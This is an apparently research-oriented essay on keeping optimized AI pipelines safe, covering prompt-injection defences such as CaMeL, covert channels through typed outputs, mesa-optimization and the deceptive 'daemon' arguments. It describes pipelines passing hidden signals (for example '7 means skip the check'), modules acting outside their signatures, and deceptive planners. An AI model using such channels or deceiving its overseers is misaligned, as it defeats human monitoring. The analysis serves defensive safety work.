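A whitelist restricts a pipeline to what the listed tools can do, in some order. If the list contains only a keyword search, a calculator and a form for drafting replies, an engineer can work out every kind of effect the pipeline might have on the outside world. This is no longer possible once the list includes a code interpreter, because code can do the job of nearly any tool the designer left out. Even under a time limit like the one on AFlow's Programmer operator, code can perform billions of elementary operations. A command line, or a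 database connection that accepts any query, weakens a whitelist in a similar way.

One solution is to replace the interpreter with narrower tools, such as a calculator if the pipeline only needs arithmetic. Another is to keep the interpreter and use the machine's permissions to enforce the limits that people expect the whitelist to enforce.

### How much fits through a typed output

A typed signature limits a module only as far as it limits the values the module can return. An output with N possible values can carry at most log₂ N bits per run.

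*L3M* (2026), a paper on a runtime for AI agents, describes an agent that handles bug reports and needs information from web pages that anyone can edit. The agent calls a program that passes the page to a separate model with no tools or access rights, instead of reading the page itself. The program prompts this model to judge whether the page reports a certain kind of bug, then returns only one of three values to the agent, "yes", "no" or "unclear". Any other reply from the model, including a failure or a timeout, becomes "unclear".

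A three-way label carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If a module's signature instead declares its output to be a string of up to 500 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000^500 = 10^2500 strings of full length, or about 8,300 bits. Both modules have typed signatures, but the second can pass on over 5,000 times as much information. An engineer can test how the next module responds to each of the three labels while its other inputs stay fixed, but can't test every one of 10^2500 strings.

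Many useful outputs fall between these extremes. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let one model pass only integers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list to another. For a bug-fixing agent, the message contains one of 52 bug categories, one of three difficulty estimates, and a list of suspicious code regions, each with a file number, one of eight roles, and a first and last line. In a repository of 4,096 files with up to 1,024 lines each, a region takes 35 bits: 12 for the file, 3 for the role and 10 for each of the two line numbers. A message with five regions carries about 180 bits, roughly a forty-fifth of the free string.

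Jacob and colleagues argue that a number cannot contain an instruction because an instruction needs at least some free text. This is reasonable when the sender is an outsider and the receiver has no reason to treat the number as a code. It is less convincing for an optimized pipeline, because the same optimizer may write both the sender's and the receiver's prompts. If it found a pair of prompts in which 7 means "skip the check" and the score went up, it would keep them. The limit on capacity would still hold, because it does not depend on what the values mean. An integer without an upper limit sets no such limit, since computers store text as numbers and a large enough integer can encode any message. Jacob and colleagues restrict their shopping agent's review scores to the range from 0 to 10, and they cap the length of lists to prevent decoding.

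Repetition also weakens the limit. A hundred three-way labels can carry up to 158 bits, about as much as 20 characters of plain text, if the receiver keeps them all. A signature covers only a module's inputs and outputs, so a module with access to the company's email can send a message and then return a valid "no".

### What a checker can establish in advance

Ideally, a designer would check whether each candidate pipeline will ever pursue a goal of its own. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, rules out a checker that always gets this right. It states that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether what that program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

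Suppose a checker could decide whether any given pipeline pursues a goal. Take any program P, and build a pipeline that first runs P in isolation, where it cannot affect anything. If P finishes, the pipeline starts a routine known to pursue a goal. If P runs forever, the pipeline never does anything else. The pipeline therefore pursues a goal exactly when P finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether any given program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Rice's theorem is strictly about the relation between inputs and outputs, while goal pursuit also depends on how a pipeline chooses its actions, but the construction works for both.

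The undecidability proof requires a search space that contains the constructed pipelines. A space of unrestricted code contains them. A text-only space does too if the model is universal and can reason without limit, so freezing everything except the prompt does not make goal pursuit decidable in that case. This is why the theorem of Qiu and colleagues is relevant to safety.

A checker can still be useful if it is allowed to answer "don't know" or reject some harmless pipelines. The most reliable way to build one is to check a pipeline's structure instead of its behaviour. No checker can decide for every program whether it will ever change a customer's record, but an engineer can confirm from a configuration file, before the first run, that a pipeline's database account can only read. If the database enforces that permission, the pipeline cannot change records through that account.

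Other structural properties work in the same way:

- If the system deletes all of a pipeline's memory and files after each run, no module can carry a plan over to the next one, though the optimizer's prompts still can.
- If a counter outside the pipeline stops it after 50 model calls, the run ends, whatever the modules are trying to do.
- If a module has no tools, it can affect the world only through its output.

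Each of these restrictions excludes harmless pipelines along with harmful ones, because some legitimate tasks need write access, memory or time. A pipeline can still pursue goals under any of them, but without some of the means it might need.

If inputs have a maximum length, each run stops after a fixed number of steps, and everything random comes from a finite set, then there are only finitely many possible runs. A checker could in principle go through them all, and Rice's theorem would no longer rule out such a check. This helps very little in practice, because there are 10^2500 possible customer messages of 500 tokens, more than any computer could ever try. The checker would also need a test for goal pursuit that works on a finished run, and a record of actions does not show why the pipeline took them.

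### Exclusion by construction in computer security

The best-developed examples of structural guarantees come from work on prompt injection, in which a model reads outside text, such as a web page or an email, and follows instructions hidden in it. Training makes models more resistant but provides no guarantee. Some designers therefore assume that the outside text will fool the model, and build the rest of the system so that a fooled model cannot do much harm. A designer could treat a module whose prompt came from an optimizer the same way.

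*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted input, the system must make it impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

| Design pattern | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from predefined actions and never sees their results, so the results cannot influence it | It can pick the wrong action |
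| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data, so the data cannot add a call | The data can alter the content of a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted value, so one document cannot affect how another is read | The value for that document can be wrong |
| Dual model | The model that has tools never reads outside data, and the model that reads the data has no tools | The content that the tools receive can be wrong |
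| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before any outside data arrives, and the data cannot change the program | The data can change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply, so the request cannot shape the wording | The request still determines the first action |

These patterns resemble the restrictions on pipeline optimizers. An action selector is a whitelist without an interpreter, planning before execution fixes the topology for a single run, and map-reduce relies on a narrow output type. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues choose each restriction to exclude a particular outcome, whereas most optimizers are restricted to make the search easier.

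CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, is a full implementation of the code-then-execute pattern. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from outside data when the program calls it. A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the designer's policies, which might forbid emailing private data to anyone not permitted to read it.

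The main guarantee is control-flow integrity, which means that every tool call in a run must come from the program that the privileged model wrote before it could see any outside data. The data can determine which branch of the program runs, but it cannot create a new one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this does not guarantee that the data is true. False information can still make the program take a legitimate but wrong branch. CaMeL's policies on data address part of this problem, but they need tools with a clear meaning. A policy can restrict "send an email", but it is hard to write one for "click at this point on the screen".

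Restricted programs are also easier to check. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates each CaMeL program into a finite-state machine and runs a standard verification tool on it before any tool call. The translation is possible because CaMeL's Python does not allow arbitrary "while" loops. The checker treats each allowed loop as if it could end after any number of iterations. This keeps the number of states finite and misses no violation within a loop, but the checker rejects some safe programs.

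The checker can verify rules about the order of tool calls and the origin of their arguments. Nikolaou and colleagues tested it on seven such rules in a scenario based on a company's security team, including getting human approval before disconnecting a computer and eventually closing or escalating every incident ticket. They wrote one unsafe plan to break each rule, and the checker caught all seven plans. It could also handle 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses for a standard set of test tasks. Most of the others depend on facts known only during the run, such as who has access to a shared file at that moment.

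### Where the guarantees stop

A pipeline can lack a guarantee that each of its modules has. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, studied systems in which one CaMeL agent calls one or more others as tools. They proved that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, no such system has control-flow integrity if any tool returns untrusted data, even if every agent has it individually. The failure occurs when one agent passes on text that it treated as data, and the next agent receives that text as an instruction from its user.

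Their solution gives every call between agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel, so the guarantee applies to the whole system again.

The result points to a risk for optimizers that can rewire a pipeline. Suppose an optimizer connects two modules that are safe on their own, and its type checker confirms that one returns a string and the other accepts one. The pipeline may still have lost its guarantee. Preventing this would require types that distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted data, which a simple label like "string" does not do.

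A more basic limit for pipeline optimization is that CaMeL assumes the planner is trustworthy and protects it only from untrustworthy data. If an optimizer rewrites the planner's prompt, CaMeL treats any unwanted objective in that prompt as trusted, and control-flow integrity ensures only that the system faithfully carries out the resulting plan. Tool-call policies and checks like CaMeLoT's still apply, provided the optimizer cannot edit them. To keep CaMeL's full guarantee, a designer would have to either restrict the optimizer to tuning the quarantined model or find another reason to trust the planner.

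### The cost in completed tasks

These designs can lower task completion a little or a lot, depending on how much a task relies on information that the restriction blocks. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without any attack. The first three rows are from Jacob and colleagues, who restricted the types of data. The others are from Peters-Gill and colleagues, who used CaMeL agents with separate channels on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks.

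| Task | Model | Unrestricted | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% |
| AssetOpsBench | GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| AssetOpsBench | Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.9% |
| AssetOpsBench | GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 48.2% |
| AssetOpsBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 26.8% |

A shopping agent loses nothing when it receives two scores per review instead of the text, and a scheduling agent needs little more than a list of possible times. But the plain-language explanation in a bug report often matters, and a short list of categories and line numbers can't replace it.

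Most CaMeL failures occur because the planner must commit too early. Sometimes the need for another step is clear only after a tool returns its result. An ordinary agent can then add the step, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already contains a branch for that case. The two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, lost 8 and 20.5 percentage points, while GPT-4.1 lost 33. Better planners seem to anticipate more possibilities, although with 112 tasks each figure is uncertain by six to nine points either way.

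Open-ended tasks are harder to plan in advance. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The plans needed an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for simpler office tasks, and about half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used. The restricted agents retained at most 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models. *Twin Agent* (2026) makes a similar point about software engineering, that a plan fixed in advance does not let an agent keep inspecting its results and revising its strategy, as the work requires.

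## How likely a search is to find a rare configuration

A search space that still contains some goal-pursuing pipelines may be safe enough if the optimizer is unlikely to pick one. The likelihood depends partly on how rare these pipelines are and how many candidates the optimizer tries, but more on whether pursuing a goal helps a pipeline score well.

### When searching beats following rules

Hubinger and colleagues asked when training would produce a network that searches for good actions itself instead of following rules learned during training. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training would not favor a network that searches. But the best chess and Go programs at the time searched through possible moves during the game.

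They describe the trade-off with a simple model. Suppose a system faces N situations, each of which requires completely different behaviour. Optimization can happen during training or while the system runs, and they measure both in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Training has P bits to spend. Building a system that can do x bits of search by itself costs f(x) of them, and the rest must cover all N situations. The optimization that each situation receives is therefore

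(P − f(x))/N + x

The x is not divided by N because the system can direct its whole search at the situation in front of it.

Suppose P is 10,000 and building a 10-bit search takes 1,000 bits. With 10 situations, a system without search gets 1,000 bits per situation, and a system with search gets 910. With 1,000 situations, the system without search gets 10 and the one with search gets 19. The system with search gets more bits per situation when there are more than 100 situations.

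Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it helps show what changes when an optimizer edits a pipeline instead of training a network. The language model in the pipeline can already plan, because its developers supplied most of f(x) when they trained it. The optimizer only has to find an instruction such as "list several approaches and choose the best". If finding that instruction takes 20 bits instead of 1,000, search is worthwhile once there are more than two situations.

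Planning is also easier to reach by searching over pipelines than by training a network, because adding one sentence to a prompt can be enough to make a pipeline plan. Most training methods improve a network through small changes, so they are likely to find a planner only if partial versions of it also score well. But a planner may need many of its parts in place before it helps at all.

Another condition is the network's capacity, meaning the range of algorithms it can represent. Freezing a pipeline's topology or signatures does not reduce the capacity of the model inside it. A designer has more control over memory, which Hubinger and colleagues also list. Memory matters because a system that can store intermediate results has more time to complete a long computation.

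They expect a bias towards short solutions to favour search as well. For one long maze, a list of every turn may be longer than a program that can solve any maze. Training biased towards short programs might then produce the general solver, even if it used only that one maze. Limiting prompt length, which makes prompts easier to inspect, could similarly make planning more likely. A 100-word prompt can't fit a separate rule for every kind of customer message, but it can easily fit "work out what the customer needs and plan how to provide it".

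A penalty on running time makes a planner less likely to emerge, because applying rules worked out in advance is faster than searching. But Hubinger and colleagues call such a penalty a "double-edged sword", because it also makes any planner that does emerge more likely to pursue a substitute for the intended objective, which can be quicker to compute. Their example is human evolution. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which is much more complicated than disliking pain. Similarly, a support pipeline under a tight token budget might aim to stop customers from writing back, because that is easier to judge than whether it solved their problems.

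Hubinger and colleagues suggest that engineers could reduce the need for hidden search by building an explicit search into the system, so that training has to supply only the objective. Drexler similarly argues that a system trained with access to an efficient outside resource will tend not to develop the same ability internally, and that its use of the resource is easy to identify. This approach works less well in a pipeline because the models in the other modules have already learned to plan, though a separate planning module may make some of the planning visible.

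### From density to probability

Suppose one in 10,000 pipelines in a search space has some unwanted property, so its density p is 10^-4. If an optimizer draws k pipelines uniformly at random, the chance that at least one has the property is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The chance of finding the rare configuration is 0.2 per cent with 20 draws, 0.6 per cent with 60, and 63 per cent with 10,000. A typical Meta-Harness run tries about 60 harnesses.

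Most users run only the highest-scoring pipeline, though, so it also matters how the property relates to the score. If the two are unrelated, that pipeline has a 0.01 per cent chance of having the property, however many pipelines the optimizer tries.

A search is much more likely to find configurations with a rare property if that property tends to come with a high score. White, Safari and colleagues (2022) note in *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey of programs that design neural networks, that random search with k tries will, in expectation, find a design in the top 100/k per cent. A thousand tries should therefore reach about the top 0.1 per cent.

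Suppose the unwanted pipelines all lie in that top 0.1 per cent, evenly spread. They then make up a tenth of it. The best of 1,000 draws has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of falling in the top 0.1 per cent, and so about a 6 per cent chance of having the unwanted property. Selecting the best draw therefore makes the unwanted property more than 600 times as likely as it is in a single draw.

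| Number of draws | At least one draw has the property | The winner has it, if it is unrelated to the score | The winner has it, if all such pipelines are spread evenly through the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.01% | 6.3% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.01% | 10% |

The last column levels off at 10 per cent because further draws don't change the mix once the search reliably reaches the top group. If the unwanted pipelines were instead the best 0.01 per cent, one would win whenever the optimizer drew any of them, so the winner's chance of having the property would match the second column.

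These figures assume exact scores. A pipeline that answers 80 per cent of questions correctly can easily score 76 or 84 on a set of 100, so the top-scoring pipeline is often a worse one that scored high by chance. This noise weakens selection for every property, including unwanted ones.

An even mix near the top is plausible because very different motives can produce the same score. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. It earns the same reward whether it seeks doors or red things, and the difference appears only in a maze with blue doors. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* extends the point to trained AI systems. Some researchers expect these systems to pursue reward, others expect a collection of context-dependent habits, and others an almost arbitrary long-term goal, but all of these would produce behaviour that training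 favours. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that systems that behave almost identically in training can behave radically differently in use. When the score cannot distinguish two kinds of pipeline, the optimizer will usually select the kind it proposes more often.

### Narrowing a space towards good designs

A smaller search space can contain fewer unwanted pipelines and still have a higher density of them. Suppose a space holds a million pipelines, of which 100 have an unwanted property, and 50 of those score in the top 1 per cent. If a designer who knows roughly what good pipelines look like restricts the space to the 10,000 best, the number of unwanted pipelines falls from 100 to 50, but their density rises from 0.01 to 0.5 per cent. The chance that 20 random draws include at least one rises from 0.2 to 9.5 per cent.

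The density of unwanted pipelines rises whenever a restriction keeps a larger share of them than of all pipelines. A restriction that targets the means of misbehaviour can lower the density. If removing the code interpreter eliminates half of the million pipelines but 90 of the 100 unwanted ones, the density falls from 0.01 per cent to 0.002 per cent.

Designers usually restrict a search space to improve performance. White and colleagues explain that a small space with many hand-picked decisions makes good designs easier to find but limits novelty. Random search does surprisingly well in highly engineered spaces where strong designs are common, but poorly in some large, diverse ones. Designers who engineer a space in this way do some of the selecting before the search begins. The best of 20 draws from the top 1 per cent of a space is about as good as the best of 2,000 draws from the whole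 space, and about as likely to have an unwanted property that helps the score.

### Proposals that are not random

Real optimizers don't sample configurations uniformly. An evolutionary search, for example, picks high-scoring configurations, changes them slightly and tests the results. This can make a rare configuration much easier to reach.

If an unwanted pipeline needs four independent ingredients, each with a one-in-ten chance of appearing, a random draw contains all four one time in 10,000, so a uniform search needs 10,000 draws on average. An optimizer needs far fewer tries if each ingredient raises the score by itself. It can add ingredients one at a time and keep every improvement, which takes about ten tries per ingredient, or 40 in total. If the ingredients help only in combination, the optimizer loses this advantage, though an archive that keeps weaker designs, like that of Hu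 and colleagues, can partly restore it.

A language-model proposer is even further from a uniform draw. It writes sensible instructions nearly every time, and "make a plan first" is a very common one, so an instruction's density in the space of all strings is a poor predictor of whether the optimizer will try it. The proposer can also use the feedback it reads to aim for whatever the evaluator rewards.

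A language model's training data may also skew its proposals. Drexler points out in *The Resource Frame* (2026) that language models learn from vast amounts of writing by people who want to survive, gain power and pursue long-term aims. They can reproduce these patterns when the context calls for them. A model that writes instructions for an agent could thus include ambitions that the task doesn't need, because people often write about capable agents that way. The skew could also go in the other direction, since developers train models to follow instructions and avoid harm. The size and direction of the effect are unclear without measurements of what a given proposer writes.

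### Whether selection favours agents

Drexler and the essayist Gwern Branwen disagree about what strong selection produces. Drexler argues that it produces bounded systems as long as the tasks are bounded. If a task has clear limits in space, time and scope, effects outside those limits add nothing to the score, so selection does not favor them. If computation is also penalized, Drexler writes, optimized components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination".

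This is a good argument about the parts of a pipeline that the optimizer can change. But a general language model used for translation keeps all its other abilities, because the optimizer usually doesn't change its weights. Penalizing computation can eliminate unnecessary calls and shorten the model's reasoning, but it cannot remove the model's abilities.

Drexler expects developers, perhaps with help from AI, to notice and avoid architectures that misbehave in unexpected ways. But when a program chooses the architecture, it will avoid them only if the developers have built that preference into the metric or the search space.

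*The Resource Frame* updates the argument to cover language models. Evolution selected whole organisms for survival, whereas machine learning selects parameters and designs for usefulness, a process Drexler compares to breeding domestic animals. This usually produces "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when asked but has no underlying drive to preserve itself. Drexler claims that survival drives do not arise by default, and that some ways of organizing capable systems keep them steerable. He does not deny that AI systems can behave in goal-directed ways.

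The breeding comparison fits pipeline search fairly well. An optimizer keeps or discards whole pipelines, somewhat as evolution does with organisms, but it selects them using a metric that people chose. Drexler's claim that it is enough to find some architectures that avoid the problem is weaker. That may be enough for an engineer who then builds one of them, but an optimizer picks from the whole search space, so it may not return a safe pipeline even if some exist.

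Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that selection favours agents over tools. Branwen defines a tool as an AI that only provides information or predictions and leaves the actions to people, whereas an agent acts by itself. Part of the argument is economic. If human review takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. Users therefore gain more from removing the reviewer as the program improves.

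The other part is about performance. An agent can do anything a tool can, since it can decline to act, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. Branwen also expects agents to be better at learning and answering questions, because they can choose what to examine next. In one toy learning problem, the number of examples needed to reach an error rate ε is proportional to 1/ε if the examples are random, but only to log(1/ε) if the learner chooses them. Ignoring constants, reaching an error rate of 1 per cent takes roughly 100 random examples or 7 chosen ones. In a harder case, such as gripping an object with a robot arm, random movements might not include a single success to learn from.

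The argument that agents include tools is correct about the best possible system, but an optimizer with a limited budget may not find the best system in a larger space. Branwen accepts a version of this limit, noting that an agent needs enough data to learn when acting does not help. White and colleagues similarly observe that random search can do poorly in large, diverse spaces.

Branwen also uses "agent" to cover more than goal-pursuing configurations. A pipeline that reads its first search results and then decides what to look up next is an agent in this sense, even if its only aim is to answer the question it was given. Even if Branwen is right, selection favours planning and acting, not necessarily the pursuit of aims beyond the task. Planning and acting are ingredients of goal pursuit, so a space full of pipelines that do both is closer to the unwanted configurations than a space of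 fixed procedures is.

Drexler and Branwen describe different kinds of task, so their positions conflict less than they first appear to. Drexler's account fits the network-management searches of WirelessAgent++, which replaced an agent with direct tool calls. Branwen's fits the industrial maintenance tests, where CaMeL agents performed worse because they had to plan everything in advance. The toy model of Hubinger and colleagues predicts both outcomes, because in it search outperforms rules worked out in advance only when N is large. A designer who wants selection to work against planning should therefore consider the variety of the validation tasks as carefully as the list of permitted modules.

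### Whether the smallest circuit can deceive

If planning takes computation, a strict enough limit on computation might exclude unwanted planners altogether. In *Open question*, Christiano (2018) considered an extreme case. He asked whether the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves some problem could be a "daemon", meaning a system with its own goals that solves the problem only because doing so serves them.

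Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task could not contain a daemon. A daemon has to work out whether it should do the task well. A smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and fix the answer as "yes", so it would never decide otherwise. But this is hard to prove, because the daemon's reasoning may be so entangled with the useful work that no efficient procedure can separate them.

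The discussion below the post narrowed the claim. The shortcut removes one kind of daemon, which performs well in order to get something that good performance leads to, such as its own survival. Another kind pursues something that normally leads to good performance, just as people who like eating and making friends tend to leave descendants. The smallest circuit might well use such a substitute goal, because it saves computation. Christiano thought the second kind was more likely, but easier to deal with by testing the system in a wider range of situations.

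Hubinger and colleagues then offered, as a speculative conjecture, that the smallest circuit for a problem cannot be an optimizer. A few months later, Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, gave a conditional argument that it can at least produce deceptive behaviour:

1. Take a set of tasks so varied that the smallest circuit for all of them works by learning. For each task, it searches for a good policy and then runs it.
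2. Suppose that for at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine the tasks into a single large task that starts by presenting one of them.
4. The smallest circuit for the large task is the same circuit as before, so it runs the deceptive policy when that task comes up.

The loophole is that "the fastest search algorithm does not produce the fastest model". The size limit applies to the circuit as a whole, but the policies it finds need not be minimal.

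One commenter doubted the first step, suggesting that the smallest circuit might skip the learning and directly contain the right policy for each task, or at least a set of very good shortcuts. Hubinger replied that storing solutions takes a larger circuit as the number of tasks grows, while the learning procedure stays the same size. Another commenter noticed that the proof uses no facts about deception and would work for any property. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks has the property on one of them, then some single task has a smallest circuit with the property. The existence of such a set is still an assumption.

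A later commenter on Christiano's post calls the argument "reasonably convincing" and suggests a repair. If people find a search method that is both safe and competitive, they could reward the outer system for using it in its own internal searches, though the commenter says it is unclear whether this would work.

Restricted pipelines have a similar loophole. An optimizer may have to build its pipeline from a short list of modules in a fixed order, but this does not limit the plans and programs that those modules write during a run. Hubinger had to assume that the smallest circuit would contain a learning procedure, whereas a pipeline built around a language model already contains a model produced by one.

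## What neural architecture search shows about narrow search spaces

The calculations about rare configurations used invented densities. Neural architecture search, the use of programs to design neural networks, can provide real ones, because researchers in the field have compared narrow search spaces with wide ones and sophisticated search methods with random sampling. Most of these experiments date from 2019 and 2020. Their accuracy records have since been beaten, but they remain some of the most direct measurements of how restricting the search space changes what a search finds.

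### From whole networks to cells

A neural network for images passes each image through a series of operations. A convolution slides a small grid of learned weights over the image to detect local patterns. Pooling replaces each small patch with its average or largest value. A skip connection passes its input on unchanged. The architecture specifies which operations a network has and how they connect, and training then sets the weights.

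Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, describe the search as two nested problems, in which an outer level picks the architecture and an inner level trains its weights. White and colleagues write this as

minimize L_val(w\*(a), a) over all a in A, where w\*(a) is the w that minimizes L_train(w, a)

Here A is the search space, a is an architecture, w is a set of weights, and L_train and L_val are the errors on the training data and on separate validation data. Most pipeline optimizers solve only the outer problem, because their modules use pretrained models.

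Programs have designed neural networks since the late 1980s, but the field grew quickly only after 2017. Early search spaces often described the whole network as one graph. One of them allowed any arrangement of layers up to 25 deep. According to White and colleagues, such spaces are very slow to search. The best hand-designed networks repeat the same small pattern many times, so in 2018 a group at Google built a program that searched only for the pattern, called a cell, and stacked copies of it in a fixed skeleton.

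*NAS-Bench-101* (Ying, Klein and colleagues, 2019) defines a cell space small enough to test completely. Every network has one convolution, then three stacks of three identical cells, then a final classification layer. Each cell has an input, an output, up to five operations between them and at most nine connections. Each operation is one of three types (two sizes of convolution and one kind of pooling). With 21 possible connections and five operations to choose, the space has 2^21 × 3^5 ≈ 510 million encodings, most of which are invalid or duplicates.

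| Search space | What the search can vary | Number of architectures |
|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101 | One cell with up to five operations | 423,624 |
| DARTS | Two cells, each with eight connections and eight possible operations per connection | About 10^18 |
| NASNet | Two cells, each with 17 nodes besides its inputs | About 10^35 |

In pipeline terms, all three have a whitelist of operations and a partly fixed topology. The search can change the connections inside a cell but not the skeleton around it.

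### Search against chance

If nearly every design in a search space is good, even a clever search can improve results only a little. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends comparing every method with two random baselines. Random sampling draws one architecture and returns it, so its expected accuracy is the average for the whole space. Random search draws many, scores each one and keeps the best.

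In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) compared random search with DARTS, a name that refers to both a search method and its search space. Training every candidate from scratch would have taken too much compute, so they used weight sharing, a shortcut that DARTS also uses. All candidates share one set of weights, so the program can score a new design without training it first. Li and Talwalkar trained the shared weights on random designs, used them to score thousands of other random designs, and then trained the most promising ones from scratch.

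They ran this on two standard tests. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. Penn Treebank is a body of English text on which a network predicts each next word and is scored by perplexity, where lower is better.

| Test | DARTS, as published | DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | Random search with shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, error | 2.76% | 2.78% | 2.85% |
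| Penn Treebank, perplexity | 55.7 | 55.9 | 55.5 |

Random search did slightly worse in repeat runs, with an average error of 2.92 per cent over six runs on CIFAR-10 and a perplexity of 56.5 in a second run on Penn Treebank. Even so, the gap was much smaller than earlier papers had suggested, partly because they gave random search so few tries. The random baseline published with DARTS tried 24 designs on CIFAR-10 and had an error of 3.29 per cent. Li and Talwalkar also ran a version of random search that did not share weights and abandoned weak designs early. It tried more than 700 designs in about the computing time of their DARTS rerun and had an error of 3.03 per cent.

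In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) compared eight search methods with random sampling, which ought to be easier to beat, on five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they trained eight designs found by the method and eight random designs from the same space, using the same training procedure. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the method's designs had a lower average accuracy than the random ones. The largest gain over the random average was 2.87 per cent, and the largest loss was 3.44 per cent.

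Yang and colleagues also fully trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space. Their mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 97.03 per cent, with a range of 96.18 to 97.56. The researchers then made the space deliberately worse by replacing its efficient convolutions with plain ones, and trained 56 random designs from it. The distribution of accuracies shifted by only 0.18 percentage points. They concluded that the hand-designed structure mattered more than the operations the search was choosing.

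The training procedure also mattered more than the search method. Switching from the simplest procedure to the most elaborate one raised the accuracy of random designs by over three points, whereas the best search on CIFAR-10 gained 0.69 points over random sampling. Retraining a design from a different random starting point changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average, which was enough to change the ranking of 32 designs considerably. When designs are this close in accuracy, the top one may rank first largely by luck.

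Sciuto, Yu and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, where they compared search methods with random selection. According to the conference version, the leading algorithms performed about as well as random selection on average.

Ying and colleagues trained every design in NAS-Bench-101 three times at each of four training lengths, over five million networks in total, so the density of good designs can be calculated without sampling. Most designs were more than 90 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10. The best averaged 94.32 per cent, compared with 93.12 per cent for a cell modelled on ResNet, a well-known hand-designed network. Only 11 other designs came within statistical error of the best. A random draw from the 510 million encodings has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding one of these 12, so a random search with 2,000 draws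 would miss them all about 96 per cent of the time.

Most designs in the space exceed 90 per cent accuracy, but the top group is very rare, so the density of "good" designs depends heavily on the threshold. A search that makes small edits can reach the top group more easily than that rarity suggests, because similar cells tend to have similar accuracy. More than a third of the encodings (35.4 per cent) are within six edits of a top design, and accuracy still gives a search some guidance over about that distance.

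Because the table is complete, readers can also use it to check what the search space excludes. No design in NAS-Bench-101 averages 95 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, which anyone can confirm by sorting the results. The same check works for training time and number of weights, which Ying and colleagues also recorded, but not for properties that nobody measured.

Search methods still have value. Shukla and colleagues reviewed published results in 2026 and found that methods based on nested optimization theory are generally more accurate and efficient than methods that sample designs. But results from different papers combine the effects of the search method, the search space and the training procedure. Yang and colleagues designed their comparison to separate these effects.

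A pipeline space built only from modules that engineers already use might be as full of good designs as these cell spaces. A random pipeline from it would probably work fairly well, but it would also have any flaws those modules share.

### Programs made of basic operations

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) removed as much of the expert design as they could. Their system searches for a complete learning algorithm, written as a list of instructions that act on a small memory. The instructions use 65 operations that people typically learn by high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. Real and colleagues excluded derivatives and any concept from machine learning.

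Each candidate program has three functions. Setup prepares the memory, Predict computes an answer for an example, and Learn changes the memory once the right answer is available. Predict and Learn alternate during training. Only Predict runs during validation, and its error there is the program's score.

To measure how rare good programs are, Real and colleagues drew random programs and counted those that beat a hand-designed reference. On linear regression, one of the easiest tasks in machine learning, only about one program in 10^7 did. They had already narrowed the space to the necessary operations and fixed the length of each function to match a known solution. They report that good programs for even a trivial task can be as rare as one in 10^12.

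Their software could test up to 10,000 programs per second on one processor core. At that speed, a random search would need about 17 minutes on average to find a one-in-10^7 program. A one-in-10^12 program would take about three years, or a little over a day on 1,000 cores. Random search can therefore find even extremely rare programs when tests are this fast. Pipelines are much slower and more expensive to test because each test needs calls to a language model.

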